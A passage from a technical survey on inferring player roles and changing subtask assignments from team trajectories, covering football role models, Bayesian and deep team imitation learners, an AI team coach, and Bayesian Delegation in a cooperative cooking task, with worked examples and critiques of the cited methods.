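4. Refit the model of the roles to the simulated tracks.

Training stops when the policies no longer improve on held-out data. In the second step, each policy receives its teammates' simulated positions and learns to match the real players' movements. For football, the simulations were one step long at first and were gradually extended to ten steps, or one second, because starting with long simulations would have made training unstable.

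The model of the roles is a hidden Markov model whose hidden state is the player's role. It learns where players in each role tend to be, given the opponents and the ball, and how often players switch roles. Because it handles one player's track at a time, on its own it could label three players as left defenders and nobody as a right defender. The assignment step prevents this by matching players to roles one to one.

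In this example with two players and two roles, the log-likelihoods below measure how well each player's track fits each role. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| | Left role | Right role |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | −1 | −2 |
| Player B | −1.5 | −6 |

Both players fit the left role better than the right. The best single fit is A on the left, with a log-likelihood of −1, but choosing it first forces B to the right and gives a total of −7. Putting A on the right and B on the left gives −2 − 1.5 = −3.5. This matching is optimal because moving from left to right lowers A's score by only 1, compared with 4.5 for B. It makes the recorded movements about 33 times as probable as the other matching does (e³·⁵ ≈ 33).

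Le and colleagues sum the log-likelihoods over all steps of a sequence, so each player gets one policy for the whole sequence. A defender who covers for a teammate halfway through keeps his own policy. The hidden Markov model can also estimate his role at each step, and the policies can take this estimate as an additional input.

However, the cost formula in the paper differs from the sum of log-likelihoods because it multiplies each likelihood by its logarithm. This still selects the right matching in the example above, but it can fail on longer tracks. If the tracks were ten times as long and fitted equally well per step, the four log-likelihoods would be −10, −20, −15 and −60. The largest likelihood, A's on the left, would then outweigh the other three, and the formula would select the matching with a total log-likelihood of −70 over the one with −35. Implementations should use the logarithms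 alone.

The paper is also inconsistent about why the assignment step helps. The objective subtracts a multiple of H(𝒜 | D), the entropy of the assignment given the data, from the imitation loss. Entropy measures uncertainty, so minimising this objective favours an uncertain assignment, and Le and colleagues do describe the step as maximising entropy. Elsewhere they say the same objective maximises the mutual information between the roles and the trajectories, which would favour an assignment that the data make certain. In fact, the step simply chooses one matching and passes it to the policies as if it were certain.

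### What the inferred roles were worth

Le and colleagues' first experiment was a pursuit game in which the correct roles were known. Four predators chase one prey on a grid whose opposite edges connect, and they catch it by occupying all four neighbouring squares. Each expert predator always approached its own side of the prey. The learner saw 1,000 games but did not know which expert had which side. One version of the learner inferred the roles, and the other received the experts in an arbitrary order in each game. Both versions could query the experts, as in DAgger.

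| | Failed to catch the prey within 50 steps | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% | 18.3 |
| Copies with inferred roles | 8% | 22 |
| Copies without roles | 70% | 42 |

The true difference is larger than the one in the table, because the copies without roles had an advantage. In their games the prey always moved after all the predators, which in effect made it slower. Without this help they failed almost every time. The copies that used inferred roles caught the prey in every game when they had the same help.

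The failure without roles resembles the doorway problem. If each copy has seen its expert approach all four sides equally often and picks a side at random, the four copies all choose different sides with probability 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. They can see one another and adjust, as the replanning robots did, but 50 steps were seldom enough. The experts could correct individual moves, but this could not help much while each copy kept receiving corrections meant for different roles.

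This is a favourable case for role discovery because there were exactly four roles, each expert kept one throughout, and success required all four. Le and colleagues also judged the inferred roles by how often the copies caught the prey, and did not report how often the roles matched the true ones.

There is no such certainty in football. Le and colleagues took 7,500 sets of trajectories, about 1.3 million frames, from the 45 matches and trained ten policies, one for each outfield position in the defending team. They measured error as the average distance in metres between simulated and real players on a pitch of about 110 by 70 metres. Inferring the roles reduced this error substantially compared with leaving the players in arbitrary order. The error grew less than proportionally with the length of the simulation, even though the policies had trained on pieces of only five seconds. Policies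 trained alongside the real positions of their teammates, instead of simulated ones, did worst, and Le and colleagues left them off the main graph because their error was so large.

They also compared the ten separate policies with a centralised policy that chose all ten movements together. The difference was small next to the gain from inferring roles, so in this experiment sorting the inputs consistently mattered much more than controlling the players with one network. The experiment is a weak test of how much joint decision-making football defenders need, because each separate policy could see the whole team and no defender had to act on partial information. Average distance, like the squared error in the copula study, can also miss a failure to coordinate.

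### When a matching is only probable

In the two-player example, the better matching was 33 times as likely as the other. If both were equally plausible beforehand, there is still a 3% chance that A was on the left. When two midfielders stand side by side, the odds may be close to even, but the Hungarian algorithm still returns only one matching.

Baouan (2025), in *Statistical analysis of team formation and player roles in football*, showed that these forced choices distort the roles. For example, suppose the centres of two roles are one metre apart, and each player's position varies around his centre with a standard deviation of one metre along the same line. If the method always gives the left role to whoever is further left, it will estimate that the centres are 1.4 metres apart. Two roles with the same centre would appear 1.1 metres apart. Methods that force a choice in every frame therefore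 tend to make a team look more orderly than it was.

Baouan's model treats the matching of players to roles as a latent variable, a permutation that can change from frame to frame. Each role has its own bell-shaped distribution of positions. In each frame, the model draws one position per role, and the permutation determines which player stands at each. Expectation-maximisation estimates the distributions and the probability of each permutation, with every frame contributing to several permutations in proportion to their probabilities. In simulations of two players who swapped roles 20% of the time, this method stayed accurate however close the roles were, while forced assignment was accurate only when they were far apart.

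The difficulty is the number of possible role assignments, almost 40 million for eleven players. Baouan keeps only the plausible ones. Two players who swap roles must cover overlapping areas, so before fitting the model, the method can discard any swap between players whose areas hardly overlap.

Baouan applied it to 100 matches from the 2021–22 season of the top French league. The estimated formation of Rennes in a match against Nantes was 4-3-3, which agreed with the official one. The centre-backs and the centre-forward rarely changed roles, while the two wingers often changed sides, especially when defending. The estimated probability that no players had swapped roles ranged from 61% for Lorient and Brest to 87% for Troyes. A learner that relied on players' identities would therefore order the players correctly much more often for some teams than for others.

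*EFPI* (Bekkers, 2025) returned to predefined templates, which are easier to interpret. It matched players to each of 65 standard formations and kept the one with the lowest total distance. The main improvement was to stretch the team's positions to the size of the templates before matching. Without that step, the method labelled a centre-back in a compact team as a defensive midfielder, because he was too close to his teammates for the template's back line. Bekkers also added a stability setting that allows a change of formation only if the new one fits better by a chosen percentage. During one 24-second move from defence to attack, a threshold of 10% reduced the number of formations detected from four to two.

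*Modeling Matches as Language* (2026) provides some evidence that roles are visible in other kinds of data too. Its model, ScoutGPT, predicts the next event in a match, such as a pass, and learns a vector for each player. The developers hid the role labels during prediction, but the players' vectors still grouped by broad role, and those of players known for their versatility fitted that reputation. This evidence concerns a player's usual role, whereas tracking data can show which role he is filling at a given moment.

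### What a role label means

Like Alice's target boxes, inferred roles come without names, and swapping two labels everywhere gives a model that fits exactly as well. Baouan proves that, if the assumptions of the single-formation version of the hidden-permutation model hold, unlimited data would determine the roles except for their labels. An observer could then learn that one player had taken over another's role, but not what the team called that role.

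The ambiguity makes two models harder to compare, since role 4 at one club may be role 7 at another. To avoid this, Hobbs and colleagues align every learned formation with one fixed parent template. Silva and Chernova watched their clusters and then named them. A researcher who extracts roles from the logs of language-model teams also has to name them by hand.

A more serious problem is that the analyst chooses the number of roles. Le and colleagues used ten for ten players, so their model had to separate two centre-backs even if the coach regarded them as interchangeable. Such a choice can change what a model's categories mean, as Baouan's experiments show. Baouan added a second hidden variable, the phase of play, to let the formation change during a match. With two phases, and with attack and defence as the starting guess, the model instead learned one orderly formation, covering 78% of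 the frames, and a second phase for the disorganised remainder. With three, one phase tended to coincide with possession by Rennes (a correlation of 0.64), another with possession by Nantes (0.51), and the third covered disorganised play.

Even people who know the game disagree about formations. For Portugal's 6–1 win over Switzerland at the 2022 World Cup, some sources gave the formation as 4-3-1-2 and others as 4-3-3. Bekkers's method labelled attack and defence separately in five-minute segments, and it chose 4-3-1-2 only twice and 4-3-3 only once. It usually found four defenders when Portugal were defending and two or three when they were attacking. A single label was probably the wrong way to describe the match.

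Lower imitation error does not show that the inferred roles are right. Le and colleagues compared inferred roles with an arbitrary order, so their result shows the value of a consistent order. Numbering the players from left to right would also give a consistent order, and might capture much of the gain even if those positions did not match the roles the players had in mind. The algorithm also refits its roles to simulated tracks, so it may favour roles that are easy for the policies to copy. Good prediction also does not require roles. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2019 method that treats the players as an unordered set and predicted their movements better than role-based methods on most measures.

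None of this matters much for reproducing the team, but explaining the team requires evidence from outside the tracks, such as the hockey expert's labels or the official formation that Baouan used as a check. Even a correct role may leave out what the coach cares about. A defender told to guard the left side and a defender told to follow a particular striker stand in the same place as long as the striker stays on the left, so they receive the same role label despite having different subtasks. An observer can tell which instruction a defender had only from a recording in which the striker moves across the pitch.

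## Can the changing division of subtasks be inferred?

A role can last for a whole match, giving an observer thousands of frames in which to identify it, but a subtask may last only a few seconds. In the box task, Alice may set off for the top box, see that Rob has gone to the bottom one, and turn round. An imitator has only a handful of her moves from which to infer her target at step 12. Rob's moves are mainly evidence of his own target, which may be a different box.

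Several earlier methods assumed that teammates never disagree and then resolve the disagreement during a run. Some gave the whole team one hidden strategy, so members could never disagree. Others let members differ but kept each one's hidden state fixed, as Le and colleagues did when they gave each football player one policy per sequence. If Alice and Rob walk to different boxes and then agree on what to do, either kind of method has to treat part of the run as random error.

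### A private target for each member

Seo and Unhelkar wanted to learn from such runs. Their 2022 model describes each member i by four things:

- Xᵢ, the set of subtasks the member might be pursuing, which the analyst supplies.
- bᵢ(xᵢ), the probability of each subtask at the start of a run.
- πᵢ(aᵢ | s, xᵢ), an action rule that depends on the visible state and the member's own subtask.
- Tᵢ(xᵢ′ | s, xᵢ, a, s′), a switching rule that gives the probability of each next subtask.

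In the switching rule, a is the joint action, so Alice can change her target in response to what Rob has just done. Neither of her rules depends on Rob's target, because she cannot see it.

Suppose Rob waits at the bottom box for ten steps while Alice stands at the top one. An imitator whose model leaves out targets can at best conclude that both sometimes stand still for no reason, and its copies of them will do the same at random. If the model includes targets, the imitator can infer that each acted sensibly but they were targeting different boxes. It can then attribute the delay to this mismatch, and run the copies with matching targets to estimate how much time was lost.

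Misalignment means different things in different tasks. In Movers, the box task, Seo and Unhelkar count a step as suboptimal when the two teammates have different targets. In Cleanup, their other task, trash bags replace the boxes and one person can carry a bag alone, so two people heading for the same bag are wasting effort unless it is the last bag. By these definitions, 49% of their synthetic Movers data was suboptimal, compared with 7% of the Cleanup data.

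### Reading a target from moves

The inference runs forwards and then backwards through the recording. Suppose box A is to the east and box B to the west. Alice moves east with probability 0.7 if she wants A and 0.1 if she wants B. She moves west with probability 0.1 if she wants A and 0.7 if she wants B. Otherwise she waits or sidesteps. She is equally likely to want either box at first, and she switches targets with probability 0.1 between moves.

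After she moves east, the probability that she wants A becomes 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875. She may switch before her next move, so the probability drops to 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80. When she then moves west, it falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14) = 0.36.

The west move at step 2 is also evidence about what Alice wanted at step 1. If she wanted A at step 1, the probability of a west move at step 2 was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. If she wanted B, it was 0.64. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities of A and B, 0.875 and 0.125, gives 0.14 and 0.08. The probability that she wanted A at step 1 therefore falls from 0.875 to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08) = 0.64. This calculation is the backward pass, and a third move changes these estimates again.

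| Moves seen so far | Wanted A at step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.875 | | |
| East, west | 0.64 | 0.36 | |
| East, west, west | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

After three moves, the estimate for step 1 alone still slightly favours A, which would mean that Alice changed her mind. But the most probable complete history is that she wanted B all along and her first move was a slip (48%), while a switch after the first step has a probability of 38%. Seo and Unhelkar's decoder selects the most probable complete history, so it would report no change of target. A trainer who wants to discuss the run with Alice should know how close the alternatives were.

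The same calculation applies to Rob. If his first move points to B as strongly as Alice's points to A, the probability that their targets differ is 0.875² + 0.125², or 78%.

### Learning the rules at the same time

Seo and Unhelkar's Bayesian Team Imitation Learner has to estimate the action and switching rules as well as the targets, which it does by counting. If a run is labelled, an eastward step taken while heading for A adds one to the count for that state, target and action. For an unlabelled run, the forward and backward passes supply fractions to add instead. In the example with two moves, Alice's first step adds 0.64 to the count for "east while heading for A" and 0.36 to the count for "east while heading for B". The learner combines the counts with a weak prior to get new rules, recomputes the fractions, and repeats, as in expectation-maximisation.

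The original version considered every combination of the members' targets at once, so its running time grew as h|X|²ⁿ for h steps, n members and |X| possible subtasks each. With five subtasks, that is 625 products per step for two members and almost ten million for five. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, reduced this to nh|X|² by processing each member separately, which takes 50 products per step for two members and 125 for five. This loses no accuracy within the model, because Alice and Rob affect each other only through recorded moves. Once those are known, Rob's target gives no further information about Alice's.

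That independence is also a limitation. If the real pair agreed on the first box with a nod, their targets matched from the start, but the model draws the two starting targets separately. The doorway problem is the same, but with actions instead of targets.

Memory also limits the learner, because it stores its rules as tables. Movers has 38,988 visible states, or about 200,000 combinations of state and target. A full table for one member's switching rule would need 1.4 trillion entries and about five terabytes. Seo and Unhelkar therefore ignored the effect of the next state s′ on switching, which reduces the table to about 35 million entries. Most of these never receive any data, so the learner relies on the prior alone for them.

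### How many labels does it take?

Seo and Unhelkar tested the learner on synthetic teams whose true rules they knew. They gave it 20 labelled demonstrations, and then the same 20 plus 180 unlabelled ones. Policy error in the table is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true and learned action rules, which is zero when they agree. Decoding error is the proportion of steps at which the inferred target was wrong. Each cell gives Alice's figure, then Rob's.

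| | Movers, policy error | Movers, decoding error | Cleanup, policy error | Cleanup, decoding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.72, 0.77 | 0.32, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.82 |
| 20 labelled | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.54, 0.48 |
| 20 labelled, 180 unlabelled | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.33 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.42, 0.36 |

The unlabelled runs greatly improved the action rules in both tasks. They improved decoding in Cleanup but hardly at all in Movers. The difficulty in Movers seems to have been the switching rule. When Seo and Unhelkar supplied the true rule, the extra runs cut Alice's decoding error from 0.30 to 0.15. With that rule, even a policy that chose actions at random decoded 71% of the steps correctly. Much of the apparent success in inferring targets from people's moves can therefore come from knowing when people tend to change target.

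The 33 volunteers in the later study played Alice, while an AI controlled Rob. They completed 66 runs of Movers and 99 of Cleanup, and the learner trained on two thirds of each set.

| Share of labels used | Movers, decoding error | Cleanup, decoding error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Random policy | 0.72 | 0.77 |

For Movers, 20% of the runs is only about nine labelled runs, so an 80% success rate is impressive. Cleanup was harder, perhaps because it has more than twice as many combinations of state and target and its runs are shorter. Cutting the labels from 50% to 20% also reduced performance more in Cleanup than in Movers.

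The study's method of collecting labels probably made the targets easier to infer. Participants were asked for their destination at least every five steps and whenever a box changed state, about 15 times in an average Movers run of 68 steps. They could lift or drop a box only at the destination they had marked. This kept the labels accurate, but it also tied actions to targets more closely than in an ordinary team, where someone may pick up whatever is nearest without first deciding on a target. The frequent questions may also have made people plan more than they otherwise would.

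### From tables to networks

Seo and Unhelkar's Deep Team Imitation Learner (2025) replaces the tables with neural networks, so it can handle continuous positions and situations that differ slightly from those in the data. It also gives each member only their own observation, oᵢ, instead of the full state. Each member's policy has two levels. The upper level, ζᵢ(x | o, x⁻), uses the observation and the previous subtask x⁻ to choose the current subtask x. The lower level, πᵢ(a | o, x), uses the observation and the current subtask to choose an action a.

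Training repeats three steps:

1. Use the current policies to find the most probable sequence of subtasks for each member in every unlabelled demonstration. Keep the true labels where they exist.
2. Run the copies together in the environment and record what they do.
3. Adjust both levels so that the copies' occupancy measures move closer to the demonstrators'. The lower level has to match how often each observation, action and subtask occur together. The upper level has to match how often each observation, subtask and previous subtask do.

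Running the copies shows the learner where the copies' mistakes lead, which reduces compounding error, but it requires access to a simulator. In Movers, the copies took up to 100,000 practice steps.

Seo and Unhelkar also prove a uniqueness theorem. Hold the task and the other members' policies fixed, and let ρᵢ(o, a, x, x⁻) be the occupancy measure for member i, now including the current and previous subtask. Only one two-level policy has this occupancy measure, and simple ratios recover it:

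ζᵢ(x | o, x⁻) = Σₐ ρᵢ(o, a, x, x⁻) / Σₐ,ₓ ρᵢ(o, a, x, x⁻)

πᵢ(a | o, x) = Σₓ₋ ρᵢ(o, a, x, x⁻) / Σₐ,ₓ₋ ρᵢ(o, a, x, x⁻)

The upper formula gives the share of occasions on which the member worked on x next, out of all those on which the member saw o after working on x⁻. The proof treats the pair (o, x⁻) as a state and the pair (x, a) as an action. An older result for single agents then shows that the combined policy is unique, and it splits into its two levels in only one way.

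But the theorem assumes the subtasks are known. An ordinary recording contains o and a but not x and x⁻, which the learner infers in step 1. If that inference is wrong, the learner can match the resulting occupancy measure perfectly and still have the wrong policy. A second theorem shows that training settles at a local optimum under certain conditions, including that each update is small, but it does not show that this optimum matches the team's real division of work.

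### Good scores without the right subtasks

The tests used synthetic teams, 50 training demonstrations per task and partial views. In Multi-Jobs, two workers serve two or three conveyor belts. Movers now has a truck in place of the flag, and the team loses one point per step, scoring −150 if it runs out of time. In Flood, a police car and a fire engine rescue people from several sites. The table gives average task reward.

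| | Multi-Jobs, 2 belts | Multi-Jobs, 3 belts | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating team | 24.1 | 28.7 | −99 | 4.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 9.6 | 11.8 | −150 | 0.0 |
| Occupancy matching without subtasks | 14.7 | 27.8 | −107 | 5.6 |
| Bayesian learner (2022) | not run | not run | −150 | 0.6 |
| Deep learner, no labels | 16.8 | 27.0 | −108 | 5.4 |
| Deep learner, 20% of labels | 21.6 | 27.3 | −99 | 4.9 |

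The most informative comparison is the third row, which applies the same occupancy-matching method to each member separately, without subtasks. It does about as well as the unlabelled deep learner in every task except Multi-Jobs with two belts, where the deep learner's results varied widely between trials. Adding labels brought the deep learner closer to the demonstrating team in all four tasks, though only slightly in Multi-Jobs with three belts. In Flood that meant a lower score, because the unlabelled methods had rescued more people than the team they were copying. A learner can score highly because it has found one good way to do the job and dropped the others the team used.

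Results on *SMACv2*, a benchmark of simulated battles, give another reason for caution. Seo and Unhelkar used two tasks with five units on each side and demonstrators that had no subtasks. They gave the deep learner three possible subtasks per unit, and it still earned slightly more reward than the version without subtasks (9.9 against 8.4, and 8.2 against 7.8), though both won 47% of the battles in each task. There was no division of work to recover, so the extra reward probably came from an additional variable making the policy more flexible.

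Subtask accuracy, the proportion of steps at which a learner inferred the right subtask, measures recovery directly. The next table gives the accuracy of each learner for the first and second member, when trained with 20% of the labels.

| | Multi-Jobs, 2 belts | Multi-Jobs, 3 belts | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Bayesian learner | not run | not run | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.53, 0.62 |
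| Deep learner | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.61, 0.57 |

In Movers, the older method correctly identified nine in ten subtasks but scored −150, the lowest possible result, when it performed the task itself. Decoding uses recorded runs, where most situations resemble those in the training data, but a copy that acts soon reaches a situation for which its table has no data. In Flood, the two methods decoded subtasks about equally well. The older method could not handle the continuous Multi-Jobs tasks because it cannot build a table of infinitely many positions.

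### Several divisions of work fit the same recording

Why do labels make such a difference? Suppose that whenever Alice leaves the flag she goes east half of the time and west half of the time, with no pattern from trip to trip. Once she is on her way, her position explains the rest of her route. At least three accounts give every possible recording exactly the same probability:

- She chooses box A or B by an inner coin toss and always walks straight to it.
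- She has no target, and simply drifts east or west at random.
- She forms a leaning towards one side, and follows it three times out of four.

Observing more trips cannot show which of these accounts is correct. If Alice went east and Rob went west, they had different targets on the first account and no target on the second. An imitator can use the model to attribute poor teamwork to misalignment, but the model does not by itself show that misalignment was the cause.

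A recording is more helpful if it shows Alice repeatedly being pushed back to the flag and heading east again each time, because a lasting target explains this better than a fresh coin toss does. Labels help more directly. If participants had marked A before every eastward trip and B before every westward one, only the first account would fit. A few labels also give names to the subtasks, which are otherwise as arbitrary as the names of inferred roles. When Seo and Unhelkar trained the deep learner on three conveyor belts without labels, its second and third subtasks came out swapped. They warn that a learner trained without labels may also find action rules that match none of the demonstrators' subtasks.

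The analyst has to decide how many subtasks there are, as with roles. The number is obvious in a room with three boxes, but work in an operating room could be divided in many plausible ways.

### Labels from a short program

Labelling by hand is expensive, so Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Multi-Agent Trajectories using Programmatic Weak Supervision*, wrote a short program to label their data. They had about 107,000 training sequences of basketball attacks, each with five players over about eight seconds. They divided half of the court into 90 boxes, five feet on a side. The program works backwards through each sequence and labels each of a player's steps with the box where he next stands still.

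One network learned to predict labels for the five players' intentions, and separate networks learned each player's movements given all five labels. In Seo and Unhelkar's model, by contrast, the targets are private. Sharing the labels restores some of the coordination lost by imitating each player separately. When Zhan and colleagues changed one player's path and intended box, the boxes predicted for a teammate shifted so that the two players occupied different areas.

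Fourteen professional sports analysts judged which of two animated attacks looked more realistic. They preferred the labelled model to a single network for the whole team in all 25 comparisons. Against independent networks for each player, they preferred the labelled model in 15 comparisons, preferred the independent networks in 6, and called 4 a tie. The usual statistical score, a lower bound on the log-likelihood, was almost the same for these two models, at 2,362 for the labelled model and 2,360 for the independent networks. The labelled model's simulated players still went out of bounds far more often than in real play, in 15.5% of frames compared with 2.2%, though the rate for the independent networks was 33.8%.

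A cruder program, which labelled every step with the player's position at the end of the sequence, raised the out-of-bounds figure to 28.8%. A model trained without labels was supposed to learn intentions as a hidden variable, but it made almost no use of that variable, since changing its value barely changed the players' paths.

Labels like these work well for simulation, but they can mislead someone who wants an explanation. The program records where a player stopped, which may be where a defender stopped him rather than where he meant to go. In the box task, the equivalent would be to label Alice's target as the next box she lifts. If she walks towards the top box, gives up and joins Rob at the bottom one, the program will label the whole walk "bottom box". The labels will then show the pair agreeing throughout runs in which they disagreed at first. Labels based on outcomes should therefore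 be checked against at least a few reports from the people involved.

### Coaching a team from its inferred targets

Inferred misalignment is useful in practice if someone can point it out while the team is still working. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) began with simulated heart surgery, in which a junior anaesthetist has to give the drug protamine slowly but may wrongly believe that it should go in all at once. In this early version, the members' policies were known and their beliefs stayed fixed throughout. When the surgeon asked for the drug, before any error, the method had detected 119 of 155 misunderstandings (77%). Its overall accuracy was only 66%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations without a misunderstanding. The simulation also assumed that residents who communicated less were more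 likely to be mistaken, so a real team might give weaker clues.

The 2023 work by Seo and colleagues used learned policies and changing targets, and added a rule for when to speak. From the inferred targets x̂ the program estimates g(x̂ | s), the reward the team can expect from state s. It also finds the combination x* with the highest expected reward, and it intervenes if

g(x* | s) − g(x̂ | s) > c + δ,

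where c is the cost of an interruption and δ is a safety margin. Suppose a pair heading for different boxes can expect 70 points and a pair heading for the same box can expect 80. With a cost of 1 and a margin of 5, the gain of 10 justifies an interruption. If the mismatched pair could expect 75, the program would stay silent, since such a pair will probably sort itself out cheaply. After giving advice, the program also has to update its estimate of each member's target, allowing for the chance that the member ignored the advice.

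In simulations, target inference was over 80% accurate in Movers and Flood and about 60% accurate in Cleanup and a similar rescue task called Blackout. With a suitable margin, the interventions improved the team's reward in all four tasks, but no single rule for intervening was best in every task. Seo and colleagues recommend choosing the rule and its margin by running simulations with the learned model of the team.

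Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, then tried the approach with people, each paired with a robot. They trained the model on 160 demonstrations per task from 40 participants, using 30% of the labels. They then gave the learned model a target and counted how often it completed the right subtask within 20 steps. It succeeded 79% of the time in Movers and 58% in Flood, but only 38% for one site in Flood. In most failures, the model completed no subtask rather than the wrong one.

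In the trial, 30 people worked with the coach and 30 without. When the program detected a harmful mismatch, it paused the task, suggested a plan and waited for the participant to click "Confirm", though the participant could then ignore the suggestion. In Movers, the coached teams scored 90.8 on average and the others 78.6, after a deduction of one point per interruption. The difference is equivalent to finishing about 12 steps sooner. In Flood, the coached teams rescued 6.1 of the seven people on average, and the others 5.3. The coach interrupted about four times per task in Movers and about twice in Flood.

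This is good evidence that a partly wrong model of subtasks can still support useful advice, but weaker evidence that the inference itself produced the gain. The coaching program had the whole map, while the participant and the robot each saw only their surroundings, so a suggestion to go to a particular box also gave the participant new information. The control group received no suggestions. A fairer test would compare the coach with one that had the same map and recommended good plans equally often, but ignored what the team members seemed to be doing.

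## How much can be inferred from a few moments of teamwork?

Seo and colleagues' coaching program needed 160 demonstrations of each task before it could estimate what a team was doing. People often need far less. Someone who looks into an unfamiliar kitchen for a few seconds can usually tell which cook is making the salad, because the observer already knows what a salad requires and assumes that cooks walk towards the things they need.

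Inverse planning reverses the usual process of choosing actions to suit a goal, by working out which goals would have made the observed actions sensible. For a team, the observer lists every possible division of the work, uses a planner to compute how the members would probably act under each one, and applies Bayes' rule to what they did to calculate how likely each division is.

### Two cooks

Suppose Alice and Rob have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, and each takes one. The observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice has the tomato. Alice then takes a step that is three times as likely if she has the tomato as if she has the lettuce. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the probability rises to 0.75. A second step of the same kind makes the odds 9:1, a probability of 0.90, and a third makes them 27:1, a probability of 0.96. If Rob steps towards the lettuce at the same moment as Alice's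 first step, and his step is equally informative, the two factors multiply and the observer reaches 0.90 at once.

The factor of three comes from the planner. The usual assumption is that a member who is working on subtask 𝒯 chooses actions with probability

P(a | s, 𝒯) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the value that the member can still achieve on that subtask after taking action a in situation s. The number β expresses how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best action.

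In *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) deduct 1 point from their simulated cooks for each time step and another 0.1 for moving. Suppose the tomato is to Alice's east and the lettuce to her west, with nothing in the way. If she wants the tomato, stepping west instead of east loses her 2.2 points, 1.1 for the step and 1.1 for the step back. A step east is therefore exp(2.2β) times as likely if she wants the tomato as if she wants the lettuce. This ratio is about 3 when β is 0.5 and about 17 when β is 1.3, the value Wu and colleagues use. At 1.3, the observer is 95% sure after one step east that she wants the tomato. If both vegetables are to the east, the same step doesn't help the observer tell which one she wants.

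### Helping with a job or taking another one

In Bayesian Delegation, a method from Wu and colleagues, the cooks themselves make this kind of inference. Each cook keeps a probability for every allocation of cooks to subtasks. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four allocations, including the two in which both cooks work on the same subtask. The prior rules out subtasks that cannot start yet, such as plating a tomato that nobody has chopped, and favours those that the cooks can finish quickly. At every step, each cook updates these probabilities from everyone's latest actions, picks the most probable allocation, and does its own part. The probabilities reset whenever the set of available subtasks changes, so a cook does not learn its partner's habits.

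When updating its beliefs, each cook uses only what everyone can see and ignores what it privately intended a moment ago. This helps the cooks coordinate, because the history they all see acts as a common signal and leads them to nearly the same beliefs. Small differences remain because each cook runs its own planner, which explores partly at random. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, follows the beliefs of two cooks making a salad. At first neither was sure who should chop the lettuce, but their beliefs converged without any messages.

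What a cook does next depends on whether it shares its subtask:

- If the partner has a different subtask, the cook predicts the partner's movements and plans its own best route around them. To keep this prediction simple, it assumes that the partner expects everyone else to stand still.
- If they share a subtask, the cook imagines one planner controlling both of them and carries out its own half of the plan. Cooks found out in this way that they could pass food across a counter.

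The experiments combined three recipes with three kitchens. One kitchen was open, one had a narrow gap between its sides, and one had a counter that completely separated the cooks. Each run ended after 100 steps if the dish was not ready. The table gives average results for teams in which every cook used the same method. A reversal is an action that undoes the previous one, such as stepping right after stepping left.

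| Method | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Reversals, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 1.0 |
| Same, but all allocations equally likely at first | 50.4 | 56.8 | 5.3 |
| Same, but beliefs never change | 37.6 | 41.3 | 2.6 |
| Two cooks never share a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 13.1 |
| Each cook takes the quickest subtask and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 | 17.2 |

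The last two methods did badly partly because they could not plan to pass food and so failed in the divided kitchen. In the third row, two cooks who never learned anything from each other's behaviour needed only 2.3 more steps than those who did, a gap about as large as its standard error. With two cooks, then, most of the performance came from the sensible prior. With three cooks the gap was 6.8 steps, more than twice its standard error, so watching the others clearly helped.

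Watching each other also mattered when the cooks made the salad in the divided kitchen. They could assemble it in three orders, but neither could make it alone, so they had to settle on the same order. Cooks whose beliefs never changed often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, because neither would put anything down.

Working with a stranger is a harder test. When Wu and colleagues paired different kinds of cook, Bayesian Delegation almost lost its advantage over its closest rivals. It averaged 48.3 steps across its partners, compared with 48.8 for the version with equal starting probabilities and 50.0 for the version with fixed beliefs. One reason is that a pair can do well when only one cook has a good prior. Two cooks with equal starting probabilities took about 50 steps together, but when one of them was paired with a Bayesian Delegation cook, the pair took 37.

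Wu and colleagues also compared the method with human observers. They showed six short scenes to people recruited online, 45 of whom passed a comprehension check, and asked how likely each allocation was as the scene unfolded. In one scene, a cook puts a chopped tomato on the counter. She may be passing it to her partner for plating, or freeing her hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, plating becomes more likely, and the model's estimates shift accordingly. Its estimates correlated with people's better than those of any alternative, although in some scenes they were much closer to certainty. Wu and colleagues had chosen β to fit these human judgements, so the match is not entirely a prediction. Nor does it show that the model's inferences are correct, since human observers can also misinterpret what the cooks are doing.

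The method has trouble detecting when one cook's part of a shared job is over. A cook who has passed both vegetables across the counter could move on, but the method still treats that cook as busy until the partner finishes chopping. The number of allocations also grows exponentially with the number of cooks, and Wu and colleagues expect larger groups to need hierarchies, norms and conventions.

### Who is on whose side?

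The cooks all wanted the same meal. In many groups the observer must first work out who is cooperating with whom. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, address this with Composable Team Hierarchies, which build models of alliances out of three operations:

- Best response finds the best policy for one agent when everyone else's behaviour is already part of the environment.
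- Joint planning treats several agents as one, adds up their rewards, and gives each agent its part of the best combined plan.
- Replacement takes some agents' policies and builds them into the environment, which leaves a game with fewer players.

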